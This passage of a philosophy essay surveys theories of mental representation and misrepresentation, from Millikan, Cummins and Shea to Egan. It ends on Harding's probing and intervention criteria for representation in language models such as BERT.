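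Millikan and Cummins disagree mainly about how the consumer reads the vehicle. Millikan requires the producer to make a vehicle that matches the world according to the rule its consumer can use. Cummins requires only that the vehicle match its target, even if the system cannot use a vehicle of that kind or has it upside down. Millikan finds it peculiar that Cummins's account of content appeals to what a vehicle is for but ignores how it is meant to work. On Cummins's account, an application could be correct even if the system broke down when it tried to use the vehicle.

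Millikan and Cummins also disagree about beliefs and desires. Cummins first gives an application its content and then assigns it a role, for example as a belief or a goal. For Millikan, the role helps determine the content. A belief represents a condition that must hold for its consumers to succeed in the way they historically have, while a desire represents what its consumers have the function of bringing about. She objects that Cummins never explains why a vehicle's role as a belief or a goal is not part of the function that fixes its target.

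### The problem of projection rules

Millikan's most serious objection is that a vehicle's structure does not determine what it matches. An isomorphism preserves specified relations, but nothing about a physical vehicle specifies which relations those are. A map of Chicago is a sheet of paper with ink on it. To compare it with the city, someone must first decide which objects on the sheet to count, such as lines, blobs of ink or square centimetres of paper. They must then decide which relations among these objects matter. Distance is an obvious choice, but the objects also differ in darkness, thickness and the order in which the printer laid them down. They must make the same choices for the city. Even then, there may be several ways to pair the two sets of objects, as there were with the children and parents in the music class.

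A *projection rule* specifies which parts and relations of the vehicle correspond to which parts and relations of the thing represented. With no restriction on the rule, almost anything matches anything. Millikan points out that, in the extreme case, someone could treat a whole map as a single object with a single property, and it would then match any other object that has a property.

A vehicle may match its target under some projection rules and not under others, so whether applying it is an error depends on the rule. Cummins cannot appeal to the consumer's rule without making content depend on use. He therefore needs another account of which rule determines correctness.

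A chess table shows the difficulty. Suppose a program stores this one, where *P* is a white pawn, *K* is white's king and *k* is black's:

POS(2,1) = P, POS(5,3) = K, POS(5,7) = k

If we read the table from the top row down, row 1 is the edge of the board farthest from the player with the white pieces. White's pawns can become queens when they reach that edge, so this pawn is one move from becoming a queen. If we read the table from the bottom row up, row 1 is white's own edge, so the pawn is on its starting square and needs at least five moves to reach the other side.

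Suppose the pawn on the real board is one move from becoming a queen. A program that reads the table from the top down will advance the pawn and gain a queen, while one that reads it from the bottom up will plan as if the pawn had yet to move. Millikan can say the table is correct in the first program and in error in the second. Cummins has to say the table matches the board in both, since its structure fits both positions, so he must attribute the second program's bad play to how it processed a correct representation.

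Cummins could reply that only natural relations count, such as the relation between neighbouring squares. This would rule out all but eight of the roughly 10⁸⁹ ways to pair the 64 entries of a table with the 64 squares of a board. The eight that keep neighbours next to each other are the four rotations of the board and their mirror images. His own example also survives this choice. Kings, bishops and knights move in the same way in every direction, so a stalemate between them is still a stalemate after any rotation or reflection. P3 is a stalemate and P2 is not, so the table of P3 misrepresents P2 on all eight readings. The reading changes the evaluation of the position only when there are pawns, which move in one direction.

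But this reply assumes that being neighbours is a relation in the table. Computers commonly store such a table as a single line of 64 numbers, row after row. The entry for (1,8) is then next to the entry for (2,1), although these squares are on opposite sides of the board, and the entries for (1,7) and (2,7) are eight places apart. (1,7) and (2,7) are neighbours because the program moves a piece between them by adding 1 to the row number, which is a fact about how the program uses the table. So even the restriction that would rescue Cummins's example seems to come from the consumer.

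### Schemes of representation

Millikan thinks Cummins makes his claims plausible by tacitly relying on a *scheme* of representation, a settled way of pairing a range of vehicles with a range of things. Cummins's notion of a forced error depends on such a scheme, because a forced error is one that a system's scheme makes unavoidable. If any projection rule were allowed, some vehicle would always match, and no error would be forced. Once the scheme is in place, it makes sense to ask whether a particular map matches Chicago.

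Schemes also change where we should look for structure. The important match is between the set of possible bee dances and the set of possible locations, because turning a dance by 20° corresponds to moving the nectar by 20°. Facchin calls this a structural space. A single dance has little internal structure that matches anything. Cummins, by contrast, mostly has in mind maps and tables, which match what they represent part by part.

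Millikan argues that language has the same kind of structure as the bee dance. Reordering "John loves Jane" to "Jane loves John" changes who loves whom, and "John loves Jane" differs from "June loves John" in other systematic ways. Cummins excludes sentences from his theory because their meaning is conventional. But Millikan points out that the bee dance is also arbitrary, apart from the history and engineering of bees, because something other than an angle could have stood for direction. The whole system of dances still maps onto the whole system of locations, and that is not arbitrary. If this mapping is enough for the dance to represent by isomorphism, it is hard to see why parts of language should not do so too.

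### Is isomorphism doing any work?

Millikan often described isomorphism as the basic relation between a representation and the world, and function as an addition that accounts for error. Shea argues that this gets her own theory the wrong way round. On his reading, function alone fixes content, and the isomorphism is only a result.

He imagines two populations of bees in which the number of waggles in a dance represents distance. In the first, the watchers fly 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. In the second, they follow a scrambled list. (In real dances a longer waggle means a greater distance, but the argument does not depend on this.)

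| Waggles | Orderly bees fly | Scrambled bees fly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Among the orderly bees, a dance of three waggles represents nectar at 100 metres, because that is where nectar had to be for the watchers to find it. Among the scrambled bees, the same dance represents nectar at 60 metres for the same reason. If the dancers were equally reliable, the second population would have found as much nectar as the first. The first mapping's orderliness is therefore not part of what makes it the right one.

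The scrambled mapping is an isomorphism too. Going from one waggle to two, then to three, and so on, corresponds to going from 75 metres to 300, then to 60, then to 150 and then to 100. This relation between distances is odd, but the mapping preserves it. Shea argues more generally that any theory that assigns a different content to each vehicle will produce an isomorphism of this sort. The bees succeeded because there was nectar at certain distances when dancers performed certain dances. This natural relation picks out one mapping from the many that exist.

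Shea offers this as a friendly correction, because it protects Millikan from the complaint that isomorphisms are too easy to find. That complaint counts against a theory in which isomorphism has to select a content, but in Millikan's theory the consumer has already selected one. Shea allows that structure may play a larger role in other cases, such as using a street map to compare the lengths of two routes.

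Millikan accepts most of this. According to Ryder and colleagues, she replies that by "isomorphism" she always meant a correspondence between natural relations, not just any mathematical mapping. She disagrees with Shea about *productivity*, the capacity of a system to represent things it has never represented before. Shea thinks this requires an orderly rule. Under the first population's rule, a dance of six waggles means nectar at 50 metres, while the scrambled list stops at five waggles. Millikan calls the scrambled mapping "substitutional" and argues that it is productive too.

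Shea seems right about the six waggles, since a list has no implications for items not on it. But Millikan's reply has some merit if dances vary in more than one way. Two arbitrary lists, one of five distances and one of twelve directions, would together give contents to 60 dances, even if bees had never performed some of them.

The consumer may not always select a single content. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, argues that several familiar objections to teleosemantics are versions of one problem, and that Millikan's theory still leaves content indeterminate, although she denies it. For example, the places where earlier bees found nectar were also places where they found sugar and food. We could explain their success by citing any of the three, and watching where the bees fly will not tell us which of them the dance is about. So Millikan's theory does better at selecting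 a rule for direction and distance than at determining what is supposed to be there. This is a weakness, but a smaller one than Cummins faces, since he has no way to select even the direction.

### The upside-down card

Millikan put her question about projection rules directly to Cummins, whose *Reply to Millikan* (2000) appeared in the same issue of the journal. His book had already used a toy car called the Autobot to give one answer to the worry that a structure matches too many things. Johnson describes the car in detail. It pulls a card through its body as it drives through a maze. A pin in the card's jagged slit steers the front wheels, so a left bend in the slit turns the car left. If the slit has the same sequence of bends as the route, the car gets through.

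If someone inserts the card upside down, every left turn becomes a right turn and the car goes the wrong way. But the slit is still isomorphic to the route, under a mapping that pairs left with right. Cummins accepts that the card represents the route either way up. He compares it to a badly oriented map, which will not get you to your destination, "but that is not the map's fault". The correct information is there, but the system has failed to exploit it. He also accepts that the card represents many other things, which he considers harmless because the car's success or failure is explained by whether its target is among them.

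Johnson objects that we cannot tell whether content and target match until we know what the content is. Cummins has a reasonable answer, which is that we can check whether a target is among the many things a card matches without singling out one of them as the card's content. A vehicle can therefore be in error without having a unique content.

But Cummins's answer works only if there are some things the card does not represent. If any projection rule is allowed, the card represents every target with enough parts, and there are no errors. Cummins has to limit the rules, and the Autobot example shows how hard it is to do this without mentioning the consumer. Suppose a factory prints a card with every bend reversed. The car goes wrong, and the natural explanation is that the factory made a card for a different maze. But the new card has the same shape as the old one turned over, so Cummins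 must say that it represents the original route correctly. He could exclude the mapping that pairs left with right, but the only apparent reason to do so is that the car's steering does not work that way.

This answer therefore does not resolve Millikan's objection. Cummins has shown that a vehicle can match many things and still be in error, but not that its structure determines which things it matches.

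### Content that a system cannot yet use

Cummins later argued against Millikan's theory instead of defending his own. In *Representation and unexploited content* (2006), he and four colleagues define *unexploited content* as content that a representation has but that the system containing it cannot currently exploit. They argue that any theory of content suitable for cognitive science must allow for such content, and that teleosemantics cannot.

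Learning provides the most natural examples. Suppose a young rat stores a map of a maze, and the map preserves both the order of the turns and the lengths of the passages. At first the rat can use only the order, so it follows routes it already knows. Later it learns to compare lengths and chooses the shorter of two routes. It seems natural to say that the map represented the lengths all along and that the rat learned to read them. Millikan cannot say this, because on her theory the map did not represent lengths until the rat had a consumer whose function was to use them.

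The derived functions that allow for new dances do not solve this problem. A bee that sees the first ever dance at 84° can follow it immediately because its existing rule covers that angle, but the rat has no rule for lengths and needs to acquire one.

The paper suggests that philosophers overlooked unexploited content because they failed to distinguish representation from indication and tended to think of representation as reference. A warning light is an indicator, and once someone knows what turns it on, there is little more to find in it. Similarly, a name only has to pick out its bearer. A map usually contains far more than any one user takes from it, and a theory based on lights and names could easily leave this out.

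A good reply for Millikan is to describe the case in terms of isomorphs. Before the rat learned to compare lengths, its map had distances proportional to those in the maze. That explains why the rat could learn to choose shorter routes without exploring the maze again, and why a rat with a list of turns could not. The explanation requires the match to exist before the rat uses it, but does not obviously require the match to be *content*. If Cummins insists on calling it content, he has to say the same of the map's other matches, including those with mazes the rat will never visit and with things that are not mazes. We single out the match with the maze's lengths only because we know what the rat went on to learn.

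Another difficulty arises if the map had a length wrong before the rat could use lengths. On Cummins's own view, whether this was an error depends on the function of the mechanism that made the map. If its function was to represent the whole layout of the maze, the length was wrong from the start, but if it was only to represent the order of the turns, the map could not yet be wrong about lengths. The first option is hard to defend on a historical account of function unless accurate lengths had helped the rat's ancestors, in which case some earlier consumer must have used them.

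Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, doubts that we must choose between form and use. He argues that some representations may get their content from their form and others from what they do in a system. But Cummins's examples do not show that form is enough even for maps. The case for unexploited content supports only the claim that a vehicle's structure can match the world in ways a system has yet to use, and that this match can explain what the system is able to learn.

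## Shea and others: structure counts only when the system exploits it

The dispute between Cummins and Millikan leaves two unattractive options. If structure alone fixes content, a representation matches too many things, but if the consumer alone fixes it, structure seems to contribute nothing. Many philosophers of cognitive science now hold an intermediate view, that a structural match contributes to content only if the system relies on it to succeed at something. Artiga (2026) calls this view *structuralism* and includes in it the claim that vehicles used in this way differ from mere detectors and are among the clearest cases of representation.

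Shea illustrates the idea with the Survey of India, which mapped the country under colonial rule. The pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched India's towns, mountains and rivers under some correspondence. The surveyors produced a match that people could use, because readers can easily see distances on paper and the corresponding distances on the ground mattered to the colonial government.

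### Task functions

A theory of this kind has to say what success is without assuming that the system already represents anything. Shea does this with *task functions*. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system produces the outcome robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and relevant external conditions. Second, either someone designed the system to produce the outcome, or producing it in the past helped the system's ancestors survive and reproduce, reinforced the behaviour through learning, or kept the individual organism alive.

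Reaching for an object meets both conditions. If an experimenter moves the object while someone is reaching for it, their arm adjusts, even if they don't notice the change. People who put on goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees miss by nearly that much at first, but after repeated attempts they can touch the object again. A ball that constantly shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from almost anywhere inside it, but reaching the bottom is not a task function because the ball isn't responding to anything.

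A system can acquire a task function through learning, even if that function never helped its ancestors. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres acquires a task function that does not help it survive. Training might give artificial networks task functions in a similar way.

### When a match counts

Suppose that V is a relation among vehicles, H is a relation among things in the world, and *f* pairs each vehicle with a thing. Shea says there is a structural correspondence if, for every pair of vehicles:

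V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

This is the condition from the music class, except that two vehicles may correspond to the same thing. The correspondence gives the vehicles content if it meets three further conditions:

1. the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V;
2. H and the things it relates matter to the system's task functions;
3. the correspondence directly explains how the system performs those functions.

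A correspondence that meets the first two conditions is *exploitable*, and one that also meets the third is exploited. When a correspondence is exploited, two vehicles that stand in relation V represent the corresponding things as standing in relation H.

These conditions exclude many matches. For example, eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the monkeys' three alarm calls that mirrors "higher than". But the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare them, so that relation represents nothing. Shea says the relations among bee dances also represent nothing, because the watching bees use only one dance at a time. He agrees that a dance represents the direction of nectar, but he attributes this to the correlation between the two. So on his account, the bee dance, Millikan's main example of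 representation by isomorphism, is not a structural representation.

Shea also requires that V exist independently of how the system reacts to the vehicles. Otherwise any list of responses would create a relation among the vehicles, and the scrambled bees would qualify. The chess table that a computer stores as a line of 64 numbers meets this requirement, because the entries for (1,7) and (2,7) are eight places apart whether or not any program uses that fact. That relation counts, rather than the many others in the same line, because the program is sensitive to gaps of eight. A table with a pawn can still have different contents in programs that read it from opposite ends, so Shea agrees with Millikan on that question.

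### The rat's map

Shea's main example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which fires most when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. This alone does not make them a map. Cells for neighbouring places are not next to each other in the brain, and a rat could learn what to do in each place by relying on one cell at a time.

The important relation is *co-activation*, the tendency of one cell's firing to set off another's. As a rat explores, cells for nearby places come to activate one another. When the rat is resting or about to set off, the cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes, often ending where the rat has previously found food. Shea supposes that the rat compares these sequences and follows the shortest one. The task function is getting to the food. The rat can do this from many starting points, and earlier rewards have reinforced it. The rat exploits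 the correspondence between co-activation and nearness, so when two cells fire in quick succession, they represent two places as close together.

To illustrate an error with invented numbers, suppose that a delay of one millisecond between two cells corresponds to 2 centimetres of corridor. A rat at A can reach food at F either through B or through C and D.

| Corridor | Delay between cells | Length represented | Actual length |
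|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 20 ms | 40 cm | 40 cm |
| B to F | 10 ms | 20 cm | 60 cm |
| A to C | 15 ms | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| C to D | 15 ms | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| D to F | 15 ms | 30 cm | 30 cm |

The sequence through B takes 30 milliseconds and the other takes 45, so the rat goes through B and walks 100 centimetres instead of 90. The error is in the delay between the cells for B and F, which represents a 60-centimetre corridor as 20 centimetres long. The rat still reaches the food, so misrepresentation need not lead to failure. A rat can also fail without misrepresenting anything, since one with a perfect map may be too badly hurt to walk.

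Some other mapping would pair that 10-millisecond delay with 60 centimetres and make it correct. Shea chooses the mapping that best explains the system's success, even if the fit is imperfect. The rule of 2 centimetres per millisecond explains why comparing sequences has usually led the rat along short routes, and a special exception for one corridor would add nothing to that explanation. Even if the delays matched differences in light more closely than they matched distances, they would not represent light, because distances explain the rat's route-finding directly. If several mappings explain its success equally well, Shea accepts that the content is indeterminate between them.

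Structure plays a larger role in determining what is represented by place cells than it does for the bees. Shea imagines a new cell that is linked to the other place cells but does not yet respond to the rat's location. Its links alone would make it represent a place, much as an unlabelled dot on a map represents a town by its position among the other dots.

Whether real rats work this way is less certain. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp pointed out that a rat might use co-activation only to build a list of places it can travel between, and then plan from the list. Shea agreed that co-activation would not represent nearness in that case, and that even a rat comparing sequences one at a time would lack a map in the full sense. The neuroscientist John Krakauer doubted that the sequences guide navigation at all. Shea replied that newer work in humans suggests they do, but conceded that the evidence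 is inconclusive.

### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, asks what a part of a mechanism has to do to deserve the name "representation". He illustrates his answer with a version of Cummins's toy car, in which a groove inside the car steers it along a track. He gives four conditions:

1. the part works properly only if its structure resembles that of the thing it represents, as the groove must have the shape of the track;
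2. it guides action through a consumer, which in the car is the steering;
3. it can do so while neither it nor the consumer is in causal contact with the thing represented;
4. the mechanism can detect that the representation is wrong.

The third condition is *decouplability*. Without it, a key might count as representing a lock, since the key works only if its shape matches. The car is on the track, but it is decoupled in a weak sense because the track never touches the groove or the steering. A car that tried several grooves in a miniature track before setting off would be decoupled in a stronger sense, but Gładziejewski requires only the weak kind.

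Shea does not make decoupling a condition. In his reply to Krakauer, he compares representation to general relativity, which we need to explain Mercury's orbit but not the path of a cannonball, though it holds for both. Similarly, representations are easiest to recognise when a system plans offline. But he thinks they are representations because the system uses them in calculations that serve a task function, and that simpler systems that respond directly to their surroundings do this too.

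Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, define "exploit" in terms of interventions. Reshaping only the groove or only the track makes the car crash, but reshaping both in the same way lets it get through. Its success therefore depends on the match between them and not on either shape by itself. They want a causal definition because a looser one would be compatible with treating representation as a convenient way of talking. Interventions on language models could test for exploitation in a similar way.

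In *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, Lee and Calder (2023) adopt the same four conditions. They say that a structural representation helps to explain behaviour when it guides the system by corresponding to something relevant to the task, as a map guides a mountaineer. The correspondence need only be as close as the task requires, so a map with slightly wrong distances can still explain how a rat found its food. They leave open how much of cognition involves such representations, and whether there are other kinds. In *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, Miłkowski criticises Gładziejewski for claiming that only structural representations are genuine.

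### Must a system detect its own errors?

Gładziejewski took his fourth condition from Mark Bickhard, who argued that an organism can't step outside itself to compare its representations with the world. But it can detect that an action has failed. Gładziejewski describes two ways to give the car this ability. Sensors could count how often it hits the sides of the track and stop it after a certain number of collisions. Or the car could predict its distance from the sides and compare the prediction with its sensor readings. In either case, a bad result would make it look for a better groove.

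Bielecka (2016), in *The Significance of Misrepresentation for Theories of Mental Representation*, claims that a system cannot represent unless it can detect errors in its own representations. She proposes that it does so by checking whether they are coherent. Bielecka and Miłkowski (2020), in *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, argue that if a system contains or interacts with a mechanism for detecting errors, whether a representation is true or false affects what happens next. But strictly, a coherence check responds to conflict between representations, so it will miss two false representations that agree.

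Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, develop the idea of coherence in more detail. They hold that a representational mechanism refers to a target, identifies some of its characteristics, and evaluates the information it has about the target. It does this using several structural matches at once. They define a match through an example of a scanner that turns typewritten marks into characters in a computer file. For each stored character *c* and each shape *s*, a perfect match requires:

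the mark that *c* came from has shape *s* if and only if *c* is stored as the letter for *s*

So the file contains an R exactly where the page has an R-shaped mark. Since real matches are rarely perfect, Mamak and Miłkowski also allow partial ones, in which the condition has to hold for only some marks and shapes. A scanner could meet this very weak requirement by getting a single letter right, so the account has to rely mostly on comparing matches. For example, the shape of a smudged mark may suggest a *c* while the rest of the word suggests an *e*. A mechanism that registers the conflict has evidence of an error, though the conflict alone does not show which source is wrong.

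*Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues that the whole condition is unmotivated and too strong, because it would exclude representations that scientists posit to explain visual illusions. This objection seems right. If two cars have the same wrong groove and only one has sensors, both hit the wall, and the groove explains both collisions equally well. The sensors explain what the car that has them does next. Being wrong is independent of both detecting an error and correcting it, which Lee and Calder treat as a single condition even though they acknowledge that the two are conceptually independent of each other.

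Error and feedback are still linked. Many task functions exist because a system learned from earlier successes and failures, so the system was once sensitive to the difference between them. But it need not stay sensitive, and when a task function comes from evolution, no individual ever has to detect a mistake.

### What is left of the target

If use helps to fix content, it is less clear that content and target are separate, because the same task function may help to determine both.

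Gładziejewski keeps a version of the distinction. He says the object of a representation might mean either what the system's action actually deals with or what it would have to deal with to succeed. If a car with the wrong groove enters an S-shaped track, the first is that track, and the second is a track the groove would have steered it through. He identifies content with the second, and error with a mismatch between the two.

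The track the car is actually on therefore plays the role of Cummins's target. But Cummins held that function determines what a vehicle is *supposed* to represent, and that its content is just a fact about its structure. For Gładziejewski, the content specifies how things are supposed to be, and the target is whatever is there. This helps with the card that a factory printed with every bend reversed. Cummins had to say that the card represents the original route correctly. On Gładziejewski's account, it represents the mirror-image route, because the car would succeed there, so using it on the original route is an error.

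The chess program is a harder case because, as with Collins's causal account, P2 never comes about, so the program never acts on it. Gładziejewski counts decisions among the actions that representations can guide, but something still has to make this a decision about P2 and not P3. The obvious candidate is the function of the variable in which the program stored the table. Planning therefore seems to need a target of Cummins's kind.

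Shea's rat can be in error without a separate target. Correlations determine which places the cells represent, and co-activation represents how far apart those places are. Together they give a complete claim, that B and F are 20 centimetres apart. This is more like the content of Cummins's applications than that of his tables. But suppose someone moves a rat with a perfect map to a second maze that looks the same but has different distances, and the same cells fire in the same order. We could say that the cells now misrepresent the second maze, or that they correctly represent the first and the rat is using them in the wrong place. The second description needs a target, and Shea's conditions do not obviously determine which description is right.

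Shea's account still lets the same vehicle be correct in some uses and wrong in others, which is all that Cummins's argument from error requires. A history of success determines what a type of vehicle represents, and present circumstances determine whether a particular use is correct. Mamak and Miłkowski also distinguish a representation's target, what it refers to, from its content, the condition that something must satisfy. The intermediate view can therefore allow for error while rejecting Cummins's claim that content does not depend on function.

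### Systematic misrepresentation

If past success helps to fix content, can a state that has always been useful always be wrong? Christopher Peacocke imagined a creature that represents predators 30 feet away as only 20 feet away. As a result, it runs faster and is more likely to survive.

Shea replies that if the state is used only to control running, and it produces the best speed for escaping a predator 30 feet away, then it represents the predator as 30 feet away. It could mean 20 feet only if it had another use, such as aiming stones that land 20 feet away. If different circumstances had established the two uses, the state could have two conflicting contents. Shea thinks the simple systems he discusses do not have this structure.

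He does allow other kinds of regular error. An animal that bolts at every noise may be wrong nearly every time, yet its state still represents a predator, because bolting persisted as a result of the few occasions when there was one. Similarly, a guided missile may always land a kilometre north of where it should because it misrepresents its own position.

Structure does not support describing Peacocke's creature as inaccurate but effective, like the field mouse that mistakes crows for hawks, though Cummins might insist on that description. Subtracting 10 feet from every distance preserves both the order of the distances and the differences between them, so the same states match the true distances and the shortened ones equally well. Without a second use, there seems to be no reason to say that the state means 20 feet.

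### Swampman

Philosophers often test historical theories with *Swampman*, an exact duplicate of a person, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman behaves as the person would but has no past. If content depends on history, none of his states represents anything, which many people find implausible.

Shea accepts a version of this conclusion for simple systems, but leaves open whether human thoughts and conscious states have content without a history. He imagines lightning creating two monkeys. When they see a grape, one reaches for it and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. At that moment, he argues, nothing makes one behaviour a success and the other a failure. If we called every robust outcome a success, the second monkey would be succeeding at missing grapes. But once the first monkey has eaten a few grapes, getting them has helped keep it alive and reinforced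 its reaching. If damage then makes it miss, it has failed, and misrepresentation can explain why.

On Shea's view, Swampman's states would therefore soon begin to acquire content. By contrast, he says, standard historical theories would deny them content even after a long life of learning. Cummins's theory does not clearly do better. A map in Swampman's head would have its structure from the beginning, but if intenders get their functions from history, the map would have no target and could not be in error.

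### Does cognitive science explain success and failure?

Rupert (2021), in *Content without Function*, objects to the importance Shea gives to success. In his view, cognitive science explains why human behaviour differs from what a null hypothesis predicts. For example, the null hypothesis predicts no relation between a page someone has read and what they write when asked about it later. In fact the relation is strong, and the scientist's job is to model what produces it. Rupert thinks the explanation doesn't need to treat any of the answers as successes, even if teachers do, just as meteorology explains hurricanes without treating them as failures.

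Rupert also lists behaviour that is hard to classify as success or failure. After seeing the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it, people are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name furniture. People also throw a broken can-opener across the room in frustration, doodle on notebooks, and have delusions that they are dead. Judging such behaviour by the person's own goals would not help Shea, because those goals already have content. Nor is it obvious how doodling relates to biological needs. Rupert considers limiting success to the correct outputs of particular computations in the brain, but he doubts that noisy, constantly changing brain processes compute functions definite enough for this.

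Shea replies that he is trying to say which behaviour counts as success when correct representation explains it, not to identify everything cognitive science explains. Success in his sense need not be good, since a person who stabs someone in the heart may have succeeded. He says that misrepresentation helps to explain why delusions disrupt people's lives, and that priming may depend on properties of the vehicles rather than their contents.

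These replies work better for delusions and priming than for doodles. One could naturally add that states get their contents from tasks at which a system can succeed, and keep those contents when the system uses the states for something else. But Rupert points out that Shea counts two states as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way, and it may not do so across such different activities.

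Rupert's alternative brings back the disjunction problem. He would measure, for example, how strongly a state has correlated with Pat's presence in the past, and how well that correlation predicts whether someone greets Pat. But if Pat's twin walks in, causes the same state and gets the same greeting, the statistics show only that both twins cause the state.

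## Deflationary and sceptical views: the interpreter supplies the standard of error

Cummins, Millikan and Shea think that a system can be wrong whether or not anyone is studying it. They look for the standard of error in the system's function, which comes from its design or its history. Other philosophers doubt that any such standard exists in the system. Some hold that people supply the standard when they choose which ability to explain, and others that there is no misrepresentation at all.

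### Egan's adding device

Egan separates what a mechanism computes from what its states represent in the world. Her simplest example is a device that adds. A physical system computes addition if some mapping pairs its states with numbers so that entering the state for *n*, and then the state for *m*, causes it to enter the state for *n* + *m*. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan divides this mapping into a *realization function*, which groups the device's physical states into vehicles, such as numerals, and an *interpretation function*, which assigns a number to each vehicle.

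Egan calls these numbers the device's *mathematical content*. They are not unique, because if one mapping pairs three states with 2, 3 and 5, another can pair them with 20, 30 and 50 and preserve addition just as well. This does not worry Egan, because the mapping is meant to describe how the device's states cause one another, and either version does that.

The choice of function matters more. Suppose an engineer builds a binary adder but leaves out the wires that carry a 1 to the next column. Given 2 and 1 (10 and 01), it correctly shows 3 (11). Given 3 and 1 (11 and 01), it shows 2 (10) instead of 4 (100). In Cummins's terms, the content of this display is 2 and its target is 4. The device gives the right sum for nine of the 16 pairs of numbers from 0 to 3. But for all 16 pairs it correctly computes another function, *exclusive or*, which puts a 1 in every column where the two inputs differ.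 If that is its function, the target for 3 and 1 is 2 and there is no error.

Egan allows that a device can malfunction and so misrepresent the output of the function it computes. This describes an adder that normally carries but fails once because of a loose wire. It less clearly describes a device that has never carried, since the only reason to call that device an adder is that the engineer wanted it to add.

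### Content as a gloss

A mechanism can also compute its function perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a farmer uses a working adder to count sheep entering a field through two gates. The gates register 12 and 7, and the device shows 19. But one sheep got out through a hedge and came back in through a gate, so there are only 18 sheep in the field. The display is wrong if it represents the number of sheep in the field and right if it represents the number of times a sheep came in through a gate, and nothing in the adder supports one reading over the other.

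Egan calls this worldly content *cognitive content* and treats it as a *gloss*, an informal description that connects a computational theory to the ability it is meant to explain. Her main example comes from David Marr's theory of vision, in which a mechanism calculates how sharply light intensity changes across an image. The mechanism could perform the same calculation in an auditory system. Vision scientists describe it as helping to represent edges because they want to explain how animals see where things are. If a shadow in dim light produces the state they call an edge representation, they say that the mechanism has misrepresented the shadow as an edge, even though it has computed the same function as always.

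The gloss can determine whether there was an error. A frog will snap at any small dark thing that moves, including a pellet. According to Egan, a theorist interested in the frog's place in its environment will probably say that its internal state represents a fly, while one interested in how its visual system works may prefer *small dark moving thing*. The state misrepresents the pellet on the first description but not on the second.

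Egan also imagines a planet where light behaves differently, so that a mechanism identical to ours tracks shadows instead of edges. A theorist writing a textbook for both planets says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Egan uses the story to show that convenience affects which contents theorists assign. Under the new gloss, the mechanism on Earth is no longer mistaken when it responds to a shadow. For Egan, then, the disjunction problem that other theories try to solve becomes a choice of vocabulary.

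Content and target can still differ on this view, but both depend on what the theorist chooses to explain. Someone who sets out to explain how animals detect edges thereby decides both that a certain state means *edge* and that it ought to occur only when there is an edge. Egan says in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, under which some runs of a causal process count as accurate and others as mistakes.

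On this view, some interpretations are still better than others. Egan says that we could interpret a system's states as share prices only if they tracked the market. She also holds that vehicles are real and have their causal roles however we interpret them. She agrees with Shea that a structural match matters only if the system uses it. But Shea thinks a task function determines which use matters, whereas Egan thinks this depends on what the theorist wants to explain.

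Noam Chomsky goes further and denies that error and misrepresentation have any significant place in a science of the mind. He thinks such words reflect our parochial interests. Egan accepts that they do not belong to the computational theory itself, but she thinks scientists still need them, because seeing and grasping are abilities, and we already describe abilities as succeeding or failing.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that if we cannot say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. This seems right. The candidate contents for the frog's state differ on whether the frog is wrong to snap at a pellet, but they all imply that it is wrong if it snaps at empty air. Egan could reply that even this error depends on our decision to explain how frogs catch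 prey. Orlandi's comparison with an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on the context, is less helpful because people decide what the barometer is for.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, also object that Egan cannot keep vehicles in the theory while leaving content out. They point out that neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with something in the experiment, such as a feature of a stimulus. As neuroscientists revise their view of what a signal represents, they may also change their minds about which signal is the vehicle. Egan can fairly reply that a finished theory need not mention everything that helped scientists to find it. But the objection does show that the interpreter's choices enter as early as the identification of vehicles.

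### Harding's three criteria

Researchers who study artificial networks can record every activation, so they can easily find candidate vehicles. But the forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that they face the same problem as philosophers, because they too began with information and causes and then had to account for misrepresentation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes a way to test for misrepresentation.

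Harding starts with a task *D*, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The network produces an activation vector *h(s)* for each input *s*, and together these vectors form a pattern. The pattern represents a property *Z*, such as a word's part of speech, if it meets three criteria:

1. *Information*: the pattern carries information about *Z*;
2. *Use*: the network uses this information to perform *D*;
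3. *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for *h(s)* to misrepresent *Z* for some input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. She tests for information with a probe. To test for use, a researcher changes the vector so that probes become less certain about *Z* but make roughly the same predictions about other properties. The network's output should then get worse in a way that fits the loss of information about *Z*. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50 per cent each. A switch to "was" at 99 per cent and "were" at 1 per cent would not count, even if the model did worse at its task.

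The test for misrepresentation changes the vector in the direction of the truth. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher applies an intervention *a* that satisfies this condition:

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

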